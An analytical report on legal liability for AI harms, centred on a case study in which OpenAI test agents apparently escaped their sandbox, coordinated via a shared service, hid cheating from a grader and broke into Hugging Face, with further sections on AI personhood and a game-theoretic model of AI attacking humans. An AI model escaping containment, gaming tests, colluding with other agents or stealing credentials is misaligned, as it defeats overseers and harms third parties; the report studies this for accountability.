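If a country misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, a victim there cannot normally rely on the directive itself against a private company. Judges must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a victim who loses out may be able to sue the state for the delay, but these remedies are much weaker than a clear statute.

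National laws will still differ after every country has implemented the directive. The directive generally forbids states to be stricter or more lenient, but Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make it easier for claimants to use the presumption for difficult cases. The law firm Covington reports that Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to create new documents by organising what it has, whereas Finland would limit courts to deciding how a company presents existing evidence. This difference could decide a claim that depends on millions of lines of an agent's logs.

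### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, alongside the revision of product liability law. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page, the directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and created a rebuttable presumption of causality.

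The presumption was meant for a claimant who can show that a firm was careless but not how the carelessness affected the AI system's output. Suppose an employer ignores the instructions for its hiring software, and the software rejects a qualified applicant. She would have had to show that the employer breached a duty, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the rejection, and that the rejection caused her loss. The court would then have presumed that the employer's carelessness led the software to reject her. Unlike the Product Liability Directive, the proposal could have helped companies bring claims, and it could have covered lost money or discrimination where national law allowed such claims.

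The European Parliament was never united behind the proposed AI liability directive. In 2020 it had asked for a stronger rule, strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. Axel Voss, the German conservative in charge of the proposal, argued that one set of rules would be simpler than 27 (Stieffatre, *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*). Parliament's internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary in May 2025. By then the Commission had announced that it would withdraw the proposal, and it formally did so on 6 October 2025 (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026, *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*). That December, Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal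 action*). Claims based on fault therefore depend on each country's own law.

Members of parliament took up the argument again on 22 October 2026, in a debate on global AI rules. AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems during tests that year, and the Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be liable for such harm. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes we hold the manufacturer liable, and asked why AI companies should be different. She wanted a law that also covered the testing and development of AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Shortly before, Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, had said that fines under that law punish companies without compensating victims.

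On the other side, the Swedish conservative Arba Kokalari accused the Socialists and Greens of living on a different planet. She said that European developers were already falling behind and that the AI Act was a full rulebook, parts of which had yet to take effect. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had also said that the Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). Commissioner Jozef Síkela gave a more practical reason, saying that the Commission had supported the directive but national governments were reluctant and nobody expected an agreement soon (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

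Both sides' arguments had a weakness. The phone charger example is a good argument for the Product Liability Directive, which was about to treat software in much the same way. Reviving the withdrawn proposal would not be enough to give van Sparrentak what she asked for. It would have helped claimants prove negligence but would not have made anyone strictly liable, and its disclosure rules covered only high-risk systems, which probably exclude the coding agents and unreleased models behind most of the year's incidents.

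Kokalari's reply does not answer Benifei, because victims still need another legal claim when a rulebook is enforced by fines. She had a better argument for waiting, which is that nobody yet knows how well the new product rules will work. But the text of those rules already suggests that they do not cover a company's deleted database or a model under test, so waiting will not settle that question. A new law aimed at those gaps would be more useful than the old proposal. A July 2025 study for Parliament went further and recommended strict liability for high-risk AI, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*.

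### Crimes that nobody intended

Criminal law normally requires a guilty state of mind. A person acts intentionally if they mean to bring about a result, and recklessly if they know about a serious and unjustified risk and take it anyway. Some crimes, such as certain kinds of manslaughter, require only gross carelessness.

It is hard to prosecute a developer for what its model does, because the main American law against hacking generally punishes people who access a computer intentionally and without permission. If an agent breaks into a stranger's network during an ordinary task, its developer did not intend the break-in, and even recklessness about that risk would not be enough for the basic offence. The law applies more easily to a user who tells an agent to break in, because the agent is then just the user's tool.

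Prosecutors have had more success against the person operating the machine. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot left a motorway near Los Angeles, ran a red light and killed two people. Prosecutors charged the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with vehicular manslaughter. He pleaded no contest and got probation. Rafaela Vasquez, the driver in the Uber case, also got probation. Both drivers had a brake and a clear duty to watch the road, so it was fairly easy to say what they had done wrong. It is much harder to show that any one of the hundreds of people who design a driving system had a guilty mind.

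Companies can commit crimes too. Under American federal law, a company is guilty if an employee with the necessary intent commits a crime at work, at least partly for the company's benefit. In Britain, a company commits corporate manslaughter if a gross breach of its duty of care causes a death and the way its senior managers organised its activities was a substantial part of that breach. No single manager has to be guilty, which suits AI development better, but the British rule covers only deaths, not break-ins or lost money.

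A few offences require no guilty mind. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined $250 after rats got into food at one of the company's warehouses. He had delegated the cleaning to others, but the court held that he was guilty because his position gave him the power to prevent or correct the problem. An officer who was powerless to do so would have a defence.

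Legislators could write a similar offence for AI executives, and *Park* shows how it might respect the control condition. The executive must have had authority over the precautions, but need not have controlled the rats in *Park* or the model in an AI case. This seems fair if the penalty is a small fine. A prison sentence would be much harder to defend, because an executive can have full authority over safety and still not know how to make a model safe.

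### Dividing the damages

When several firms are liable for the same loss, a court has to decide how much the claimant can collect from each. In the United States, juries usually estimate percentages of fault. Courts do not use the formal measures of responsibility that philosophers and computer scientists have devised.

In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with Autopilot on when he reached down for a dropped phone. The car drove through a junction and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked vehicle, and badly injured her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury put the compensatory damages at $129 million and assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla owed about $43 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had admitted that he was not watching the road, but the jury still held Tesla partly liable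 for how it had designed and described Autopilot.

Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share of the damages, which is called several liability. Under joint and several liability, the claimant can collect the full amount from any one defendant, who can then recover contributions from the others. In California negligence cases, defendants are jointly and severally liable for financial losses, such as medical bills, but each pays only its own share for pain and suffering.

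The choice matters most when one defendant has no money. Suppose an AI agent injures somebody, causing $600,000 of financial loss and $400,000 of pain and suffering. A jury finds the model's developer 20% responsible, the company that built the agent 50%, and the deployer 30%. The company that built the agent is bankrupt and uninsured. If the other two have to cover any of its share, they split that amount in proportion to their own shares.

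| Rule | Claimant receives | Developer pays | Deployer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| California's mixture | $800,000 | $320,000 | $480,000 |
| Several only | $500,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |

Several liability seems fairer to the developer, which pays only for its own fault, but the victim bears the loss when another liable party goes bankrupt. Joint liability doubles the developer's bill in this example, but it also gives the developer a reason to check whether start-ups building on its model are insured, which a victim cannot do in advance.

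The EU's directive uses joint and several liability. A third party's contribution, such as a hacker exploiting a flaw, does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, though the victim's own fault can. A company that pays can claim against the others under national law, but customers of a small software firm can agree by contract not to claim against it. The victim could still claim directly against a start-up that supplied a component.

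None of these rules helps a victim who cannot show whose system caused the harm. Courts have occasionally relaxed that requirement. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women had developed cancer and other illnesses after their mothers took a drug during pregnancy, but could not identify which company had made the pills. California's Supreme Court let them recover damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share. That was reasonable because every company had sold the same drug. AI models fail in different ways, and some developers test theirs more carefully than others, so dividing damages by market share would make a careful developer pay for a careless rival's mistakes.

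## What did the OpenAI–Hugging Face break-in show?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. OpenAI had trained the models, set their permissions and given them their tasks, so it is much clearer than usual which firm in the value chain was in charge.

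The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI explains in its August 2026 technical report that it ran the test in a sandbox meant to keep the agents off the internet. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to customers with more safeguards. The agents were trying to cheat by looking for the test's answers on Hugging Face.

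### Three decisions before the break-in

Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a shared internal service as a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The team knew that a safeguard had failed, though it had much less reason to expect an attack on another company six weeks later. OpenAI's report does not identify the team or say whom it told.

This warning mattered more than it may have seemed at the time, because OpenAI trained the research model while the message board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round such limits, and that they did so more often as training went on. Closing the route in May might have given OpenAI a better-behaved model as well as a more secure test.

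On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. The failure came after the monitoring had worked. The staff may have thought scanning a network was normal for agents in a hacking test. They also seem not to have known that agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared service the day before.

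Whoever was on call may not be fully to blame. OpenAI now plans to clarify who has the right to pause a run, which suggests that the staff may not have been sure the decision was theirs.

OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July is the hardest to defend. The shared service had crashed late on 4 July, and the next day responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service with tighter limits and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. It then restarted its cybersecurity tests, and agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

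According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at that point about the message board or how important it was. Their own responders had known about it since 27 June. The people with the power to keep the tests paused therefore lacked information their staff had, a failure of management that the tracing condition of meaningful human control is supposed to prevent.

The leaders knew that agents had taken over a service that stood between the agents and the internet. If responsibility for the break-in traces back to an earlier choice, as a drunk driver's responsibility for a crash traces back to the decision to drink, the most plausible candidate is the decision to resume the tests. OpenAI could not have predicted the target, but it had good reason to expect another attempt to get out.

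### The break-in and the shutdown

The two companies' dates agree closely. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* summarises Hugging Face's timeline. The first action Hugging Face could recover was on 9 July, the agents entered its production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. OpenAI says the agents were collecting Hugging Face users' login details on 10 July. Reports of how long the attack lasted differ because some count the whole campaign, which took about four and a half days, and others count only the two and a half days or so that the agents spent inside Hugging Face's systems.

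Greenblatt (2026), chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 agents used the message board to help each other cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed. But according to OpenAI, they still ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that they had also accessed five customer datasets.

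Other people's mistakes were among the causes of the break-in. JFrog's software had undiscovered flaws, Hugging Face's data-processing systems had weaknesses, and some Hugging Face users had left their login details in public. Without these, the break-in would probably have failed or taken a different course, but only OpenAI decided whether to run the agents.

During the attack, nobody at OpenAI knew that its agents had got out, so only Hugging Face could respond. It detected the intrusion partly with AI. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked them because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company used an open-weight model instead. Controls on the commercial models had hindered the victim's investigation.

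Hugging Face published that disclosure on 16 July and reported the attack to law enforcement, but it still did not know whose agents had carried it out. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its own data.

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert. Less than three hours later, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials that OpenAI had found. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

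OpenAI disabled the test that day. It reported that it had shut down all work using that family of models by 23 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main research model. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version. These last delays probably did little harm, because OpenAI had already cut back the test environment's network connections. However, they suggest OpenAI had no quick way to find and stop every copy of a model. It is now building tools to halt tests across the company.

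### A misaligned model or a badly run test?

OpenAI describes the break-in as misaligned behaviour in "an outlier scenario". It says several factors combined unexpectedly: some of the test's tasks were impossible, the models had learned to keep trying for a long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assigned goal.

There is evidence for this. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents that worked longer were more likely to join the board. OpenAI also found that the models sometimes tampered with their outputs to hide their cheating from the automatic grader. In preliminary experiments after the break-in, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software it uses in its products.

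Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) reject this description in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They summarise a Princeton report on "AI model hazards", by which they mean ordinary failures of operational and technical safeguards. They count 64 days from the first warning to the last shutdown, and stress that OpenAI saw warning signs but chose not to stop, and that it had deliberately loosened its rules for some work. They also point out that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. The firings prove little by themselves, but an investigator would want to know what the researchers had reported and to whom.

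These explanations are largely compatible. OpenAI's explains why the agents tried to break out, and Nguyen and colleagues' explains why nobody stopped them. Each is less convincing as an account of the whole incident.

OpenAI knew about or had chosen each of the contributing factors, which makes it harder to call the incident an outlier. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and for working with other agents, and its staff had seen the message board twice. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites media reports that somebody had warned OpenAI that its approach to training could lead to incidents like this. The dramatic improvement with product instructions supports both sides, since it suggests that the test was unusual but also that a fairly easy precaution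 was available.

Nguyen and colleagues go too far when they write that there is no evidence "that these agents could not be controlled". OpenAI tried to contain the agents on 5 and 6 July, and they escaped again within two days. But OpenAI was able to switch the models off once it decided to, and this remaining control is why the decision of 7 July is so important.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who studied the incident also think better security controls alone will not prevent similar ones as agents become more capable. If they are right, an inquiry should examine how OpenAI trained the model as well as how it ran the test. OpenAI would still be responsible, because its people made the training decisions too.

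### Why "rogue" may help a defendant

Many people called the agents "rogue" because the agents did something nobody had asked for. Nguyen and colleagues warn that investigators who start from the model's behaviour risk supplying the company's defence.

In a negligence case, the claimant normally has to show that the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. If everyone calls the agents rogue, the break-in sounds like a crime by a stranger, and a company is seldom liable for such a crime unless it should have expected it. The word also draws attention to why the model behaved as it did. OpenAI holds nearly all the evidence on that question, and experts could argue about it for years. A jury could much more easily judge whether a company should have restarted a test two days after discovering that agents had taken over part of its network.

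California's AB 316 still allows defendants to argue that nobody could have foreseen what happened, so they could use that argument to blame a rogue agent. In its complaint against OpenAI, California tries to prevent this by dismissing "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", as quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026).

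Calling agents "rogue" can also hurt a defendant. A company that says its models act against its wishes has admitted that it had a reason to watch them closely, and it has strengthened the case for treating advanced AI as ultrahazardous. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, a nonprofit suing OpenAI alleges that the company knew of hundreds of rogue agents. The strength of the excuse therefore depends on when the company knew. It would have been fairly good in early May, when OpenAI had seen little sign of this behaviour, but it is a poor excuse for July.

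### Who has asked OpenAI to answer?

OpenAI published its report voluntarily and let METR and Redwood Research examine the agents' behaviour. Three researchers worked at its offices for six days, according to Axios. But Greenblatt notes that OpenAI limited the review to the period from 7 to 13 July, and Nguyen and colleagues add that it did not cover how well the safeguards worked or how well OpenAI had investigated. The review therefore provides a lot of information about what the agents did, but omits the decisions of May, June and early July that matter most for judging the company.

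In Bovens's terms, OpenAI was mostly volunteering information. Courts, regulators and legislators can demand answers instead, and several have begun to.

| Who | What they are seeking | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LASST, a public interest law nonprofit | A court order to stop further hacking by OpenAI's agents | Filed on 29 September in a California state court; at an early stage |
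| California's attorney general | Court-ordered changes, civil penalties, restitution and any profits from the alleged violations | Filed on 16 November after an investigation; at an early stage |
| A coalition of state attorneys general | Transparency from OpenAI about the break-in | Joint demand made |
| Attorneys general of Alabama, Montana and Florida | Answers for their own inquiries | Under way in early November |
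| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Documents and testimony on possible consumer protection violations | Subpoenas issued; investigation continuing |
| A US Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley | Answers about the break-in and the dangers of OpenAI's products | Under way in early November |

LASST argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI called the lawsuit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Hugging Face filed neither this lawsuit nor California's. It has OpenAI as a customer and may have its own reasons not to sue.

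California is suing under a law against unfair and deceptive business practices and under public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares, so it does not have to prove that Hugging Face lost money. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The complaint says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both OpenAI entities in the case, the penalty would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. A court might count the violations differently and reach a much larger sum, but the order to change OpenAI's practices would probably matter more. The state is trying to impose controls by holding OpenAI responsible,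 though only after the break-in.

The two sides disagree about how forthcoming OpenAI has been. The complaint accuses it of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a challenge every major laboratory had identified. If that is true, OpenAI and the other major laboratories already knew about the problem.

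Some accusers have been careless with the facts. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* states that OpenAI "released" the experimental model in July, but OpenAI did not release it. The error matters because many legal duties begin only when a developer puts a model on the market.

CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the FTC had confirmed it was investigating both companies. The committees of the new Congress will have to decide in January 2027 whether to continue the Senate inquiry.

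The European Commission has strong formal powers, but they are hard to apply to this case. Its AI Office could not use them until August 2026, after the break-in. OpenAI could also argue that the AI Act's duties do not cover a research model that it never offered to anyone, though that argument would be harder to make about GPT-5.6 Sol.

A criminal case looks unlikely, because nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the break-in. The law professor Ryan Calo doubts that a prosecution would succeed.

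The civil law is less clear. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. This is fair, since courts have barely begun to consider agents that break into other companies by themselves. But the uncertainty also weakens the threat of having to pay damages.

### Would other rules have stopped the test?

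California's ban on the autonomy defence had been in force for six months when OpenAI resumed its tests, and negligence law is much older. OpenAI could also afford to pay for the damage at Hugging Face. The threat of liability therefore did not prevent this break-in, but it is hard to tell why. The leaders probably believed that the rebuilt service would hold and so had little reason to think about what an accident would cost. The on-call staff would not have had to pay the damages.

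One break-in cannot show how often liability works, because nobody hears about the tests that a laboratory stopped after a lawyer's warning. OpenAI also tightened its controls considerably after the break-in. Fear of lawsuits, embarrassment, or a wish to prevent another break-in may have contributed.

The case is awkward for supporters of control too, because OpenAI had a sandbox, network limits, monitoring tools and people on call. The sandbox and network limits failed. The monitoring tools produced alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, but only the last led OpenAI to stop the test permanently.

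At the time, OpenAI had no rule that obliged anyone to act on an alert. It now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The responders on 27 June knew that the agents' activity was real, so under this rule they should have paused the run. A regulator could require such a rule and use a drill to check that staff follow it.

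OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI reached that conclusion afterwards, when it knew what to look for. The alert would also have helped only if the team had taken it more seriously than the one in June.

A vague rule might have made no difference. OpenAI's risk policy defines a "critical" level of ability, and one expert told Fortune (2026) that on a plain reading the models had reached it. But to reach that level, a model must find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", which leaves room for dispute, and OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models met the standard. The emergency shutdown bill introduced in Congress that week might not have helped either, because it exempts structured testing.

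### Incidents that nobody noticed

Hugging Face caught the intruders within days because it was monitoring its own systems. Other victims in 2026 found out much later. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of this until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Until then, it could not ask OpenAI to explain the breach. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

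Anthropic's incidents raise the same problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its cases. It judged that its models had been misaligned in these incidents, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. But a badly set-up test also contributed, as it had at OpenAI.

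In another case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026), the police complained that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it. The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam, but the police could not have known it was an AI company's mistake.

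IAPS points out that no federal rule requires developers to report on internal models or on incidents involving them, and it recommends that companies and the government share more information with each other. CNAS (2026), a national security think tank, adds that laboratories might not report even the incidents they identify. It quotes an OpenAI employee who told TIME that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company. California's investigators learned of more than 80 such incidents only after the attack on Hugging Face gave them a reason to ask.

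## Could an AI system answer for its own acts?

California and the nonprofit LASST sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. They did not sue the agents that carried it out, because American law treats an AI agent as somebody's property, with no money of its own and no legal duties. Three proposals would each change part of this:

- Treat an AI system as a moral agent that can deserve blame.
- Give it legal personality, so that it can own assets and make contracts, and victims can sue it.
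- Give it legal duties without any rights, and make a human or a firm pay if it breaches them.

Someone can accept one of these and reject the others. A company can owe damages whether or not it makes sense to blame it, and a child can deserve blame for breaking a window that her parents pay for.

### What would an AI system need to deserve blame?

Philosophers usually think people deserve blame only if they understand what they are doing and can respond to reasons against it. Many add that blame or punishment must be able to affect them, for example by making them feel guilty.

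Of the abilities an AI system would need to answer for its acts, it has the best claim to responding to reasons. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) accept that we should blame the stabber and not the knife, but they think it would be reasonable to require a knife to retract its blade if it could perceive that somebody was about to use it for murder. Current models can already read a law and reason about whether an action would break it. In later experiments, OpenAI's agents also behaved far better when they had the company's product instructions, which suggests some responsiveness. But this dependence on instructions is a reason to doubt that they understood why the behavior was wrong, just as we would doubt that a man understood what was wrong with burglary if he refrained only when somebody reminded him.

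Understanding is harder to establish. A model trained on human writing can produce a convincing apology whether or not it understands anything. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database listed the rules it had broken, but only after the deletion.

O'Keefe and colleagues take a functional view of some mental states, and suggest that an intention is largely a plan or disposition to do what furthers some end and avoid what frustrates it. By that standard, an agent probably has an intention if it looks for a test's answers and tries another route when blocked. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, deny that current AI agents have intentions the way humans do. The two views may be compatible, because human intentions normally come with conscious experience, which the functional account leaves out.

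Sparrow thought nobody could punish a machine, because it cannot suffer. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) lists purposes that a sanction could serve anyway: deterring other agents, satisfying people's wish for justice, taking a faulty system out of use, or correcting it. But engineers also correct faulty boilers and take them out of use without blaming the boilers. An AI system could therefore respond to penalties without being blameworthy.

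A further difficulty is that Fischer and Ravizza's account of control requires an action to come from the agent's own decision-making mechanism. A developer deliberately shapes a model's dispositions and can change them in the next round of training, so the mechanism may not count as the model's own. Defenders of AI moral agency can answer that nobody chooses their upbringing either, though parents have much less precise control over how a child turns out.

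Current AI systems seem to respond to reasons to some extent, but it is uncertain whether they meet the other conditions. Even if they did, their developers would not be excused, just as a soldier's guilt does not excuse the officer who ordered the crime. Nor would anyone be compensated, since being to blame does not give a system money to pay damages.

### Electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of handling damage by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. One long-term option was to make the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for compensating for the damage they cause. The AI Rights Institute's *What We Believe and What We Don't Believe* cites this as a precedent for its own proposals and describes the reasoning as pragmatic, since someone or something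 must be accountable when a machine acts autonomously.

In a 2018 open letter, more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics objected to the proposal. They thought it overestimated what robots could do and owed too much to science fiction. They also rejected each available legal model. Treating a robot like a natural person would imply that it had human rights, such as a right to dignity or pay. Treating it like a company would not work either, because a company has human beings who represent and direct it.

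The point about companies is stronger. A fine deters a company largely because its managers and shareholders dislike losing money, and some may also fear prison. Fining a robot with a bank account would deter nobody unless the robot's own goals made it care about the money. The Commission never proposed electronic personality, and in 2020 Parliament itself said that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

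### Personhood in pieces

Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society assigns because doing so is useful. They think it is a mistake to ask whether an AI system really is a person. The political economist Elinor Ostrom showed that communities split up property rights, for instance by letting somebody use land but not sell it. A legislature could similarly let courts sanction an AI system without giving it a vote, or let the system make contracts without deciding whether it is conscious.

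They give two examples of nonhuman things that have part of the bundle. In maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim, which helps when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. In New Zealand, the Whanganui River has been a legal person since 2017, largely because the local Māori people regard it as an ancestor and have duties of care towards it. An AI system that causes damage might need responsibilities like the ship's, while one that has preserved a community's language and history for generations might need protection like the river's.

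Giving an AI system only some of a person's legal rights and duties avoids the open letter's objection that a robot person would need human rights. The ship example is weaker support for personhood than it looks. O'Keefe and colleagues say that a lawsuit against a thing is really about the legal relations between that thing and human beings. If they are right, a legislature could let courts seize an agent's funds or shut down its servers without calling it a person.

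### Giving AI something to lose

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, defend legal personality for a different reason. They are worried about future AI systems that are about as capable as people, have goals their developers did not intend, and can plan to achieve them. A developer would want to shut such a system down or retrain it, and the system would have a reason to resist. Each side can either attack, meaning that it tries to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and get on with its own projects. They illustrate this with the following payoffs:

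| | AI ignores humans | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans ignore AI | 3,000 each | Humans 0, AI 5,000 |
| Humans attack | Humans 5,000, AI 0 | 1,000 each |

The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets a higher payoff by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked.

Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because it already expects humans to shut it down if they can. Promising not to shut it down helps little, because humans would struggle to make the promise credible as AI became more powerful.

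Salib and Goldstein propose giving such systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue. Humans could then, for example, trade an AI computing time for a new cancer treatment. Each trade leaves both sides better off, and an attack would end all future trades. Suppose years of trade raised the value of peace from 3,000 to 6,000 for each side. Attacking a peaceful partner would still bring 5,000, which is now less than the value of peace. Attacking a partner who was about to attack would still be rational, however, so each side also needs to trust the other not to attack.

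Once an AI system owned property, courts could also fine it or ban it from certain kinds of business, and could match the penalty to the offence. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, such as a duty on the system not to improve its own capabilities without human oversight. Because a violation might cause no immediate harm, they would base the penalty on how much it helped the system become too powerful to govern.

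Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain an AI system that could defeat humanity with almost no losses and had nothing to gain from trade. An obvious objection is that a system with rights could use its wealth to become that powerful. Salib and Goldstein think rights would still usually do more good than harm, because a moderately powerful system without rights would attack.

That conclusion depends heavily on their assumptions. The payoffs are illustrative, and today's systems seem to be what they call low-power, meaning humans can control them without granting rights. OpenAI could switch off its agents once it decided to. Salib and Goldstein would still rather grant rights too early than too late, and they reassure readers that people would override the rights if AI systems did something terrible. But rights that humans can easily take back are a less convincing promise.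 This would matter less if AI systems could be confident that humans would take the rights back only after an attack.

### Duties without rights

Ayres and Balkin would keep treating AI systems as technologies and change how courts judge the people behind them. They note that many legal rules depend on what a defendant intended or knew. In American law, for example, a public figure suing for defamation has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. If a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a senator, there may be no such state of mind to prove.

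They suggest two remedies. Courts could presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Courts could also ask whether the people who designed and used the program met an objective standard, such as reasonable care. In the senator's case, a court would look at how the developer chose its training data, what it tested, and whether it filtered out harmful answers. The strict test for defamation exists partly so that fear of lawsuits does not silence people. A program does not fear lawsuits, but its developer may, and could train it to avoid talking about politicians. A negligence standard limits this danger, because a developer that takes reasonable care owes no damages.

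Under this approach, an agent's principals (the people or firms it acts for) answer for what it does on their behalf. People can also be liable for training or supervising an AI program carelessly, or for hosting one that foreseeably harms others. Nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one. A financial adviser who must act in a client's best interests would owe the same duty if software gave the advice.

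O'Keefe and colleagues would place duties on the AI agent itself. They call such an agent a "legal actor", meaning something that can itself act and breach a duty without having any rights. This would remove the technical obstacle to making deployers liable for their agents' acts, as employers are for their employees' acts. If an agent broke into a computer, a court could find that the agent had breached its duty and make the deployer pay.

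O'Keefe and colleagues, however, mainly want to change how developers build agents. A merely loyal agent, which they call an "AI henchman", might break the law whenever this helped its user and nobody was likely to find out. They want agents to refuse to break the law, at least where the stakes are high. The case for this is strongest in government, because officials are often immune from lawsuits and because AI henchmen could carry out illegal orders that human employees would have refused. A government agency might have to show that an agent follows the law before using it.

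That makes the proposal mostly a form of technical control, so it inherits the problem that developers cannot reliably tell how a model will behave outside its tests. O'Keefe and colleagues also leave open which laws an agent should follow and how much legal risk it may take. They note that the main precedent for duties without rights is slavery, which they firmly reject as a model, and they ask whether a society could keep withholding rights from AI agents that had become important to it.

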